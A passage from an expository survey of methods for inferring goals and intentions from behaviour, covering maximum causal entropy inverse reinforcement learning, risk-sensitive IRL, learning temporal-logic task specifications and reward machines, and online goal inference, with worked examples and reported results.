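Suppose the surgeon's patient has a 70% chance of dying in the operation and is certain to die without it. The surgeon operates, so P_π = 0.7, P_min = 0.7 and P_max = 1. The scope of agency is only 0.3. The quotient for the patient's death is 0, even though the patient will probably die.

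Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients over a whole sequence of states, weighting each by the state's scope, so moments when the agent could change little have little effect on the average. In their case study, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the average scope is at least 0.5. These thresholds don't support a conclusion either way about the surgeon's intentions.

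In the simulated case, a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing. The road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the car's view. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Otherwise, a car that never moved would bring the minimum collision risk close to zero, and any driver would seem to have had ample opportunity to avoid the collision.

For the collision itself, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope was 0.18, which was too low to reach a conclusion. The program therefore generated similar scenarios with a drier or more slippery road, a more or less cautious pedestrian, and sometimes no truck. With 20 of these added, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope was 0.50, just enough to count as evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. A second driving agent's quotient settled at about 0.53, and the program stopped after 100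 scenarios without reaching a conclusion. A third agent's quotient was 0.14, which is evidence against intention. It would have been almost impossible to tell the three agents apart from the original collision alone.

A nearly unavoidable accident shows why the scope matters. A driver comes round a bend onto sheet ice and sees a pedestrian. Braking gives a 96% chance of a collision, and steering away gives 94%. The driver brakes. The quotient is 1, the same as for someone who was trying to hit the pedestrian, but the scope is only 0.02, which is too small for a verdict. Suppose we add nine scenarios on a dry road, in which braking lowers the chance of a collision from 90% to 10%, the lowest possible, and the driver brakes each time. Across all ten scenarios, the average quotient is 0.1 and the average scope is 0.72. Braking on the dry road is good evidence that the driver wanted to stop.

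A high quotient and a large scope are still weak evidence of intention in the narrow sense. When Bob set fire to his garage, he made the destruction of Alice's car about as likely as he could. His quotient for it is close to 1 and his scope is large, yet the destruction was only a side effect. A car would also score highly in every scenario if a broken sensor kept it from ever detecting pedestrians. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no access to the agent's beliefs, which is one reason they claim it provides only incomplete evidence of intention. The method also needs a correct model of the environment and the agent's complete policy. Investigators might obtain a car's policy from its software, but they can't obtain a person's policy that way.

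### Choosing as if one could pick the outcome

For people, an observer usually has to infer what they value from a limited record of their choices. The maximum-entropy approach to IRL, which earlier came up in connection with hidden steps, goes back to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every action has a certain result, their model gives a complete execution τ with total reward G(τ) the probability

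P(τ) = exp(G(τ)) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This differs from applying the Boltzmann rule at each step. Suppose three equally good routes lead across town, and two of them share their first road. A driver who follows the Boltzmann rule at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third, because it compares whole routes.

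Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77% for the junction-by-junction model and 72% for predicting the fastest route. These are good results, but the test involved hardly any chance, because a driver who turns left nearly always ends up on the road to the left.

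For situations that do involve chance, the 2008 paper multiplies in the transition probabilities:

P(τ) ≈ exp(G(τ)) × ∏ₜ T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) ÷ Z

The probability of an action is then the total probability of all executions that begin with it. This formula is an approximation that assumes randomness has "a limited effect on behavior".

That assumption can fail badly. Consider a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average, so hardly anyone should take it. The formula gives

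- gamble: 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 2,204
- sure thing: e⁵ ≈ 148

and so predicts the gamble with probability 2,204 ÷ (2,204 + 148) = 0.94. The exponential makes a win count so heavily that its low probability barely matters. The model even predicts that people who gamble will win more than 99.9% of the time, because it shifts probability towards good executions without distinguishing the part the actor chose from the part that was luck.

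The approximation causes only part of the problem. Ziebart and colleagues start from an exact version that considers each chance outcome separately and lets the actor choose a path given that outcome. In the example, this actor nearly always gambles when the gamble will win and declines when it will lose. The overall probability of gambling is then 0.11, which is far lower, but the model still describes someone who can see the future. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain that the maximum-entropy principle wrongly lets predicted choices depend on later states, which produces an "overly optimistic agent". On their windy grid, such a model would underweight the risk of slipping and would not predict that the agent corrects its course after a slip.

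There is a partial defence of the 2008 formula. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it is the exact solution to a well-defined problem. Let q(τ) be the product of the transition probabilities alone. Among all distributions p that match the observed feature counts, the formula gives the one that minimises

Σ p(τ) × ln[p(τ) ÷ q(τ)]

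which measures how far p departs from the world's own dynamics. They also provide an algorithm that computes the model exactly, and it recovers rewards better than the approximate algorithms in common use. But an exact computation of this model still gives 0.94 for the gamble. The distribution p can match the feature counts by changing what the actor chooses or by changing how the dice fall, and the formula penalises both in the same way. Real people can change only what they choose.

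### Maximum causal entropy

The remedy is to let each choice depend only on what has already happened. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, build this into the definition of entropy. Ordinary conditioning on the states would give each action the probability P(aₜ | s₁, …, s_N, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), which includes states that come after the action. Causal conditioning stops at the present:

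P(actions ‖ states) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The causal entropy is the average of −ln P(actions ‖ states). Among all policies that match the observed feature counts, the principle selects the one with the highest causal entropy. For a reward R(s) in each state, this policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = R(s) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

The observer starts at the end of the task, where V is just the final reward, and works backwards.

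In the example, Q is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for the gamble and 5 for the sure thing. The predicted probability of gambling is e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁵) ≈ 0.02. Maximum causal entropy averages over the outcomes before taking exponentials, so the gamble counts as 1. The 2008 formula does these steps in the opposite order, which in effect treats the gamble as a sure 7.7.

When each action has only one possible result, there is nothing to average, so the two methods agree and the taxi results don't change. Maximum causal entropy also still gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, because V adds up all the options from a junction instead of counting only the best one. A road that leads to two good routes is therefore worth slightly more than a road that leads to one. For a single choice, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

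Using the wrong method also distorts what the observer infers. Suppose the observer knows that the sure thing is worth 5 and losing is worth 0, and wants to learn how much the actor values the prize. The true value is 10, and the actor chooses as maximum causal entropy predicts. The actor then gambles about 2% of the time and wins a tenth of those gambles, so about 0.2% of all choices end in a win. Fitting the 2008 method's formula to that share of wins gives a prize value of about 1. The formula treats the actor as able to pick the outcome, so it can account for such rare wins only if the actor hardly wants the prize. With more observed choices, the estimate would settle more closely around 1 instead of moving toward 10.

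In the equations above, each reward depends on a single state. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to tasks where the order of events matters.

### Caution that looks like indifference

Maximum causal entropy assumes that people care only about the average result of a gamble. Many people would accept a lower average in exchange for safety, and an observer who ignores this will underestimate how much they want the thing they are being careful about.

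Suppose the gamble now pays 10 with probability 0.6, an average of 6, and the alternative is still a sure 5. Someone who goes by the average gambles 73% of the time. A more cautious person allows for the chance of winning being as low as 0.4, so they value the gamble at 4 and take it only 27% of the time. An observer who knows the true odds and assumes that everybody goes by averages will conclude that the cautious person values the prize at 6.7, because 0.6 × 6.7 = 4. However many choices between this gamble and the sure 5 the observer sees, both explanations will fit them equally well. A choice between the prize for certain and a sure 8 would help tell the explanations apart, because the cautious person would usually take the prize and somebody who values it at 6.7 would usually take the 8.

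A helper needs to know whether someone wants the prize but fears losing, or barely wants it, because a safer way to get the prize would be welcome only in the first case.

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, try to infer caution and preferences separately. They start from a puzzle by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether they will win $10 for a red ball or for a black one. No single belief about the second urn makes both choices sensible, but a range of beliefs does. Someone who thinks the share of red could be anything from 40% to 60%, and prepares for the worst, values a bet on either colour at $4 from the second urn and $5 from the first.

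Their model applies this idea to costs. If event i would cost Z(i), a person acts as if the total cost were

risk(Z) = max Σᵢ q(i) × Z(i)

where the maximum runs over a set of probability distributions q, the person's risk envelope. If the envelope contains only the true probabilities, the person goes by averages. If it contains every possible distribution, the person prepares for the worst case. Every measure of risk that meets four simple conditions has this form. One of them is that combining two risks never makes the total worse than the sum of its parts.

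To separate the envelope from the costs, Majumdar and colleagues use the fact that people prepare for a chance event before it happens and react to it afterwards. In their driving game, ten people used a joystick to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without passing it. Every two seconds the leading car drew a new manoeuvre at random, and a timer on the screen showed when the next draw was due. The inference has four steps:

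1. Once the leader has begun a manoeuvre, the participant faces no uncertainty until the next draw. The reactions therefore reveal the costs, such as how much the participant dislikes being far behind, and ordinary IRL can recover them.
2. The envelope starts out containing every possible distribution over the manoeuvres.
3. For each stretch of driving just before a draw, the program computes the highest expected cost the participant could have been preparing for if the preparation was optimal. It removes every distribution that implies a higher cost.
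4. The remaining envelope and the costs together predict how the participant will drive next.

Some participants stayed close to the leader throughout. Others fell back just before each draw and closed the gap once they saw the new manoeuvre. The leader slowed down in only 2.5% of draws, but the most cautious participant's envelope consisted almost entirely of distributions that made slowing down likely.

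The program learned from one minute of each person's driving and predicted another minute. For eight of the ten participants, it predicted the distance to the leader better than a model based on averages did, by roughly 30% in the best case. The two models performed similarly for the ninth, who seemed to go by averages. For the tenth, the program's error was twice the simpler model's, because the program had ruled out so few distributions that it predicted extremely cautious driving. More data might have fixed this.

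In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with ten participants, who used a steering wheel in a realistic driving simulator. This time they fitted the costs and the envelope together. Allowing for caution reduced the error in the predicted distance for all ten participants, by 3% to 22%.

One participant in this study shows how caution can be mistaken for a weak preference. The model based on averages gave the wish to stay close to the leader a weight of 0.23, out of a total of 1 for all the participant's concerns. The model that allowed for caution gave it 0.64 and predicted the participant's distance 13% better. For another participant, who stayed about six car lengths behind, the two models inferred nearly the same weights, but the one that allowed for caution was 22% more accurate.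 Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the weights alone cannot imitate every kind of caution. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the evidence for the new ones is indirect. The model that produced them made better predictions, and every participant was told to stay close.

When both the costs and the envelope are unknown, the separation is harder. In the simplest version of the method, the observed choices constrain only the products of each event's probability q(i) and each concern's weight c(h). Since the probabilities add up to one, summing the products over all events should give back the weights:

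Σᵢ q(i) × c(h) = c(h)

But the result is approximate, because the program treats each product as a separate unknown and doesn't require them all to come from one set of probabilities and one set of weights. In a simulation with 200 choices, the recovered weights clustered closely around the true ones. This method doesn't help with the single gamble over the prize, because that gamble provides only one product.

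Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model caution differently, drawing on behavioural economics. They apply their method to a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, which they built from a company's data on prices and travel times. Singh and colleagues object that this approach fixes the form of the risk measure beforehand, whereas theirs can recover any coherent risk measure. That flexibility has its own drawback, as the results for the participant with the nearly unlimited envelope showed.

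Even a well-estimated envelope does not show why a person is cautious. The participant who stayed six car lengths back drove as if the leader would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. The researchers did not tell participants the probabilities, so this caution could reflect a dislike of risk, unease about unknown odds, or a mistaken estimate. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that their own most cautious driver may also have overestimated how sharply the leader could slow down. An observer could learn more by telling people the odds. Drivers who had misjudged the odds or were uneasy about not knowing them should then move closer, while those who dislike the risk itself would stay back.

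## Intentions about the order of events

A cook who has handled raw chicken intends to wash her hands before she touches the salad. Whether she should touch the salad depends on what she did earlier, so a score for the present situation alone cannot express her intention. Inverse reinforcement learning, in the forms described so far, scores each state or step and adds up the scores, which works for a goal like reaching a kitchen but not for a rule like hers.

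Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) study the same problem in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, using a grid of coloured tiles. A robot has to reach a yellow tile, where it can recharge, without touching red tiles, which are lava. Blue tiles are water, and brown tiles dry the robot off. If the robot enters a blue tile, it must touch a brown one before going to a yellow one. Whether it should enter a yellow tile therefore depends on whether it is wet, which a reward function that gives yellow a single number can't express.

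Adding up the scores of the tiles doesn't distinguish "blue, brown, yellow" from "brown, blue, yellow". Both sequences contain the same tiles and so have the same total, but only the first follows the rule. Discounting makes the totals differ, but it favours the sequence that reaches the higher-scoring tile sooner. To favour the right order, the blue water tile would have to score higher than the brown drying tile, and the robot would then have more reason to get wet than to dry off.

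The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. Here it is enough to record whether the robot is wet and whether it has ever recharged while wet. An ordinary reward function can then express the rule. But an observer who is still trying to discover the rule doesn't know which facts to add.

### Tasks as sets of acceptable sequences

A task specification is the set φ of whole sequences of events that count as carrying out the task. For example, "avoid lava" is the set of all sequences that never touch red. A sequence receives a reward of 1 at the end if it belongs to φ, and 0 otherwise.

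Specifications are easy to combine, because a robot that must obey two rules needs a sequence that belongs to both sets. Adding two reward functions is riskier, since the result depends on their relative sizes. A reward can also fail when the surroundings change. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward for reaching yellow tiles and avoiding red ones, which represented lava. The reward produced good behaviour on the original grid, but when they removed one yellow tile, the path with the highest return ran through the lava. The rule "avoid lava", by contrast, means the same thing on any grid. A yes-or-no rule can't directly express an aim such as running as fast as possible, but they argue that many such aims are ways of carrying out a yes-or-no task, such as winning a race.

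Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia state the inference problem as follows. Given a set of candidate specifications, a prior P(φ) and some demonstrations X, find the φ that maximises

P(φ) × P(X | φ)

This is the same calculation as in the corridor example, with rules in place of destinations. The hard part is computing P(X | φ), the probability that someone trying to follow φ would have produced the demonstrations X.

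The 2017 method compares how often the demonstrations satisfy a rule with how often random movement would. If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule that random movement satisfies with probability q, they are (1/q)⁵ times as probable under the rule as under random movement. This factor is 1.7 when q is 0.9 and 100,000 when q is 0.1. The strictest rule that all the demonstrations satisfy therefore scores highest.

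In the test, the robot started with the rules that it must reach yellow and avoid red, and had to learn the drying rule from five demonstrations. The researchers generated 930 candidate rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "once" and "since". Some were absurd, such as a rule that the robot should be wet before entering lava. The program found the correct rule in about 95 seconds. It computed q for only 172 candidates, because when one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule is always at least as probable.

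A rule can be so strict that it only describes the demonstrations. The rule "follow one of exactly these five paths" would fit them better than the drying rule does. It wasn't among the 930 candidates, so the result depended partly on which candidates were included.

### Learning from a failed attempt

The 2017 method also treats all failures alike. Every sequence that breaks a rule is equally unlikely under that rule, relative to random movement, so a careful attempt that the wind ruins counts the same as a careless one.

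Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead use maximum causal entropy to predict each action, so that choices depend only on what has already happened. They can then measure how strongly the walk on their windy grid supports each task, even though the walk never reached yellow. A move that would usually have kept the agent on a safe route to yellow counts in favour of that task, wherever the wind then takes the agent.

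They assumed a limit of 15 steps, a 1 in 32 chance of slipping at each step, and an actor who would succeed 90% of the time. The single failed walk was more than three times as probable under "reach yellow and avoid red" as under either half of that task or under random movement. The 2017 method rated the full task a worse explanation than either half, and all three worse than random movement.

### Remembering only what matters

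Predicting actions this way requires much more computation, because the best action can now depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Researchers call this the curse of history. With four directions and two possible results for each (the intended move or a slip), one step can go eight ways, and ten steps can go 8¹⁰ ways, or about a billion.

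Most of these histories differ in ways that make no difference to the task. A binary decision diagram takes advantage of this. It starts as a tree of yes-or-no questions about what the actor chose and what chance did. Two questions identify one of four directions, and a 1 in 32 chance is the same as five coin flips all landing heads. At the end of each branch is the verdict on whether the sequence satisfies the specification. Two operations then shrink the tree:

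- Remove any question whose answer doesn't affect the verdict. Once the robot has touched lava, nothing it does afterwards can matter.
- Merge branches that continue identically. Two routes that bring a dry robot to the same tile at the same time, without breaking any rule, have the same future.

After merging, the number of different situations at each step is limited by the number of tiles, actions and chance results, and by how much the rule requires the robot to remember. The whole diagram is therefore at most

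number of steps × a constant

in size. Ten more steps add a fixed amount instead of multiplying the size by a billion. The program can build the diagram without ever building the full tree, and computes the action probabilities on it directly. This only helps if the rule needs little memory, since a rule that depended on every detail of the past could still need an enormous diagram.

### Eight explanations for six demonstrations

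The main experiment used an 8 × 8 grid on which the agent slipped left with probability 1 in 32. The task was to reach yellow within ten steps, avoid red, and dry off before recharging. The program received six demonstrations with no indication of which had succeeded. In one, the agent kept slipping and could not dry off in time.

For each candidate rule, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia set the simulated actor's reliability so that the actor satisfied the rule as often as the demonstrations did. The table gives the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstrations were under each candidate than under random movement.

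| Candidate task | Log-likelihood relative to random movement |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0 |
| Avoid red | −22 |
| Reach yellow | 5 |
| Dry off before yellow | −10 |
| Avoid red and reach yellow | 4 |
| Avoid red and dry off before yellow | −2 |
| Reach yellow and dry off first | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scored highest despite the failed demonstration. It scored 12 more than the next-best task, which means the demonstrations were about 160,000 times as probable under it. Every rule that left out reaching yellow scored worse than no rule at all, presumably because someone who only has things to avoid would take quite different routes.

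The diagram for the full task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build. A plain table of steps, tiles and actions would have needed 2,560 entries for each state of the robot's memory.

The experiment shows that the method can pick the right task from a short list, but the researchers wrote that list and included the right task in it. They also largely did not address how to choose a prior, although they consider a good prior essential for learning from only one or two demonstrations.

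### Proposing rules instead of listing them

In 2021, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replaced the list with a search over finite automata, which are diagrams of a few memory states with arrows showing which colour leads from one state to another. The drying rule, for instance, needs an arrow from "dry" to "wet" for blue and one back for brown. Because there are infinitely many automata, they guide the search using the surprise of a demonstration, which is the negative logarithm of its probability.

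In their example, the wind pushes the agent into water. It goes out of its way to touch a brown tile and then heads for yellow. If the task were only to reach yellow and avoid red, the detour would be surprising, because there was a direct route. The detour makes more sense if the direct route counts as a failure. The search turns this reasoning into a loop:

1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with the labelled examples collected so far. At first there are none.
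2. Predict how somebody with that task would act, and find a point at which a different verdict on some alternative path would make the demonstration less surprising.
3. Sample a path that branches off at that point, and reverse its verdict from success to failure or the other way round.
4. Add the path and its new verdict to the examples, and start again.

The program scores each automaton by its size plus how surprising the demonstrations would be under it, and lower scores are better. A more complicated automaton therefore scores better only if it makes the demonstrations sufficiently less surprising. To avoid getting stuck, the program sometimes accepts a worse candidate, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best so far.

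Given one unfinished demonstration and the requirements about yellow and red, the search took fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton that included the drying rule. Given two complete demonstrations and no requirements, it also found that touching red ruins the attempt, after about 15 rounds. It found probable automata much faster than a program that tried automata in order of size, and faster than a version of the search that chose branching points at random.

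The learned automata still disagreed with the true one about some sequences that were practically indistinguishable on this grid within the 15 steps the planner considered. The researchers also point out a more basic problem that no search could fix, since demonstrations on a grid without lava can't show that the task includes avoiding it.

### Inferring a program from one to three demonstrations

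Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, extend the idea from coloured tiles to a robot arm. Their candidates are short Python programs. Given a scene, each program produces a specification built from conditions to achieve, subgoals to complete in order, and constraints to respect along the way. One program can therefore express the task of standing utensils upright in a pot in order of size, whichever utensils are on the table.

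A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes the programs. A planner then checks that each program's specification fits the demonstration and scores the program in two ways. First, it compares the demonstrated plan with other plans that would have met the same specification. A detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better. Second, it measures how much the specification narrows down behaviour. A mug would rarely stay upright all the way to a coaster by chance, so if somebody keeps it upright, a program that requires this scores higher. The vision-language model then uses the scores to propose better programs.

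Zandonati and colleagues first tested this on 35 simulated tasks, such as moving the largest triangle to the top right and then the other triangles to the bottom left. The table shows how often the resulting behaviour satisfied the true task in a new scene.

| | Spatial tasks, one demonstration | Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | Tasks with conditions or counting, three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
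| With the planner's scores | 30% | 59% | 24% |
| Vision-language model alone | 19% | 22% | 14% |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate when the planner's scores were used, but made little difference without them. The vision-language model could describe what happened in each demonstration but was worse at working out which parts mattered.

Zandonati and colleagues then used a real robot arm and four longer tasks, with demonstrations of two to four minutes. They recovered the intended program for three of the four tasks from a single demonstration. In new scenes, the planned behaviour satisfied the true task 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, it did so only 10% of the time after three demonstrations, and the system never recovered the intended program. These rates count correct plans, so they leave out the times the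 arm missed or dropped objects. Four tasks are too few to say how well the method would work in an ordinary home.

### Hidden memory and corrupted records

The cook knows whether she has touched raw chicken, but somebody watching her can't see what she remembers. A reward machine is an automaton that represents this kind of memory. It moves from node to node as events occur, and the reward for an event depends on the current node.

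*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer reward machines without seeing the rewards or the nodes. If an actor in the same place behaves differently after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The paper's program collects all such pairs, finds the smallest machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes, and then fits the rewards by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

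They prove that histories of a certain length are always enough:

length = number of places × (largest possible number of nodes)²

For a robot that patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 tiles, this gives 16 × 4² = 256 events, though histories of six events were enough in practice. The theorem assumes that the observer knows exactly how likely each action is after every such history. A finite set of demonstrations can only approximate these probabilities.

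Even then, the learned machine only has to predict the same behaviour as the true machine in the same surroundings. In one test, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement in between. Once the robot had succeeded or failed, nothing it did could change its reward, so it acted at random in both cases. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted its behaviour. The true machine had four nodes but the smallest that fitted had three, so choosing the simplest explanation gave the wrong machine.

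Errors in the record make these intentions harder to infer. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for a limited number of wrong or missing events. They group each recorded sequence with all the sequences that differ from it by no more than that number, then look for a short formula that correctly classifies at least one sequence in most of these groups.

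Fahim and colleagues ran four tests in which the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of them, their method instead produced the rule that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. This reverses the true rule and leaves out the temperature, and a helper could satisfy the reversed rule by never turning the air conditioning on. The researchers also tested six other rules. They judged their formulas generally closer to the truth than those from a method that assumes the record is accurate, though none of their ten formulas was exactly right.

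### Missing events and too many rules

Most of these methods need a list of events in advance. If an observer's list includes washing hands and touching salad but not handling raw chicken, the observer can't state the cook's rule. She will seem to wash her hands before touching some salads but not others, for no reason.

A longer list also makes a reward machine harder to learn. *FORM* (2025) notes that learning quickly becomes infeasible as the number of events or memory states grows. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) instead describes a way to learn the automaton directly from raw observations such as images. But its learner is a reinforcement learning agent trained on the task itself, so it receives rewards that somebody watching another person would not.

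Even when an agent tracks the right events, a short demonstration fits many rules. A cook who handles raw chicken, washes her hands and then makes a salad may always wash her hands before making salad, or may wash them only after handling raw meat. Watching a hundred more meals with chicken and then salad wouldn't show which rule she follows, because she would wash her hands under either one. If she makes a salad on its own one day without washing her hands first, that rules out the first rule.

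Questions about well-chosen sequences can quickly narrow the set of possible formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that keeps every formula consistent with the answers so far. It constructs a sequence that satisfies only one of two remaining formulas, then asks whether that sequence is acceptable. In tests with a simulated teacher, it identified all 36 target formulas from as many as 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions when it could ask about any sequence, and 2.5 when the sequences had to be possible in a particular environment. It required the approximate length of the formula in advance.

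A helper that can ask only about possible sequences of events cannot distinguish between rules that differ only on impossible ones. This does no harm until the helper applies the rule it learned somewhere else, where those sequences can occur. For example, a robot that learned its task on a grid without water will not know to dry off before recharging when it first gets wet.

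## Plans that are unfinished, revised or abandoned

A program that learns a rule from finished demonstrations doesn't have to work quickly, but a helper usually has to guess what a person intends while they are still acting. Early steps tend to fit several goals, so a helper that acts at once will often be wrong. Waiting would make it right more often, but its help would be less useful.

Take the corridor again, with β at 0.25, and somebody who keeps walking towards the kitchen. The probability that the kitchen is the goal is 0.62 after one step, 0.73 after two, 0.82 after three and 0.88 after four. Suppose help with the right errand is worth 10, minus 1 for every step the helper has waited, and help with the wrong errand costs 10. If p is the probability of the kitchen after n steps, helping at that point is worth

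p × (10 − n) − (1 − p) × 10

on average. This comes to 1.8 after one step, peaks at 4.1 after four and then declines. If a mistake costs only 1, the best moment is after two steps. The right time to act therefore depends on the price of being wrong as well as on the evidence.

### Guessing the goal from part of an episode

In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a person's overall intention becomes clear. They assembled 15,002 episodes from short recordings of single actions, such as yawning or putting on a jacket. Each episode represented one of eight intentions, such as a morning routine or a session of office work. Their model identified the right intention 67.2% of the time after a quarter of the episode, 77.5% after half and 81.4% after three quarters. Random guessing would be right 12.5%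 of the time.

Early in an episode, almost all the evidence comes from which actions the person has performed. A simple classifier given only the names of the actions scored 67.7%, 76.6% and 82.1% at the same three points, on a slightly different measure. Adding features from the recordings to the full model improved its accuracy halfway through the episode by 2.7 percentage points. The order of the actions made no measurable difference to recognising the overall intention, partly because of how the researchers built the episodes, but order would matter a great deal for the cook with the raw chicken.

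The model was much better at predicting which actions remained than which would come next. Halfway through an episode, its top prediction for the next action was right 38.6% of the time. The next action was among its top five predictions 81.5% of the time, and at least one of the five occurred later in 93.8% of episodes. Predicting the remaining actions is enough for many kinds of help. For example, a robot can fetch a jacket that somebody will need without predicting whether the person will pack a bag first.

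Early actions can suggest the wrong intention. In one episode, a person opened a bottle, fanned themselves, made a phone call, played with the phone, yawned and stretched. The model inferred office work, but this was a morning routine, and the person went on to stand up, open a box and put on a jacket. The model's rules require its predictions to fit the inferred intention, even when that intention is wrong, so it predicted a consistent series of office activities.

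These figures also depend on the observer recognising every action correctly. When the researchers replaced the true action names with the output of a recognition program that was right 82% of the time, accuracy at the halfway point fell from 77.5% to 67.3%, about as much as the model gains by watching the second quarter of an episode. Random errors at a similar rate reduced accuracy only to 73.5%. The program's errors did more harm because it confused actions that look alike and could make several errors in the same episode. Accuracy also fell to 53.9% when part of a familiar routine served an overall intention that it had never served in training.

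### Failed and reversed plans

In those episodes, every action serves the intention, but real people overlook things, go back for them, and sometimes make their own goal impossible to reach. A Boltzmann-rational model represents this behavior poorly because it treats mistakes as occasional random slips by someone who knows the value of every action. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models a person who plans a little way ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again.

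Their main example is a maze containing a red, a yellow and a blue gem behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one run, the agent picks up the nearest key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first door on the way to the blue one. Because it didn't collect two other keys first, it can no longer reach the blue gem. Somebody watching would still say it wanted the blue gem. A method that compares the costs of complete plans, such as Ramírez and Geffner's, can't infer this because it assumes that the actor's goal is achievable.

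The simulated actor searches for a plan by exploring possible future situations, and it tends to explore the promising ones. The probability that it explores situation s next is

P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] ÷ γ)

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to goal g, and γ sets how erratic the search is. After exploring a limited number of situations, which varies at random, the actor heads for a promising one. It plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. A short search can miss the need for a second key, and the actor then carries out the flawed plan faithfully.

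The observer uses a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses and adjusts them as evidence arrives. Each guess, or particle, is a simulated actor with a particular goal and plan.

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior, and give all particles equal weight.
2. When a new observation arrives, move every particle forward one step. A particle whose plan has run out, or no longer fits its situation, searches for more of a plan. The others continue with the plans they have.
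3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if that particle were right.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones. Then propose changes to some of them, such as a goal close to where the actor is now, or a new plan from the moment when the particle and the real actor parted ways. Accept or reject each change by a rule that keeps the probabilities correct.
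5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

Most particles already have a plan for the next step, so the observer does little new planning at any one time. It never has to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance. When somebody changes course, the proposals in step 4 can bring back a goal that the filter had dropped.

Under the replanning model, backtracking is evidence about the agent's goal. In another run, the agent picked up one key, set off, and then turned back to fetch a second. A model with random slips treated the return as one more slip and still rated the yellow gem as the most likely goal. The replanning model's estimate changed to the blue gem, which needed the second key.

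Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared both models with people's judgements in a pilot study. Eight participants watched ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the replanning model and 0.51 with the model based on slips. For the run with the second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The gap between the models is large, but eight people are too few to settle how human observers reason.

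The replanning model was not always more accurate. Three quarters of the way through recordings from the maze, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time. The model based on slips did so 80% of the time, but only when the researchers let it use the recordings in advance to decide which situations to analyse. Without that help it did no better than chance, at 33%, and it took 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for the replanning model. On recordings of five real people in the maze, the replanning model scored 79%, so it doesn't depend on people planning exactly as it assumes. All these tests used short lists of possible goals, and actions whose results were certain.

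### Pauses as evidence

Planning takes time, and an observer can often see when somebody stops to think. *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes but can't pull them. One more push to the left would bring a box to position A. To get it to position B, the worker would have to push it away and then back again. The moves so far fit both goals equally well. If the worker now pauses for a long time, B is more likely, because getting the box to A needs no thought.

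They add a factor for time to the usual product over actions:

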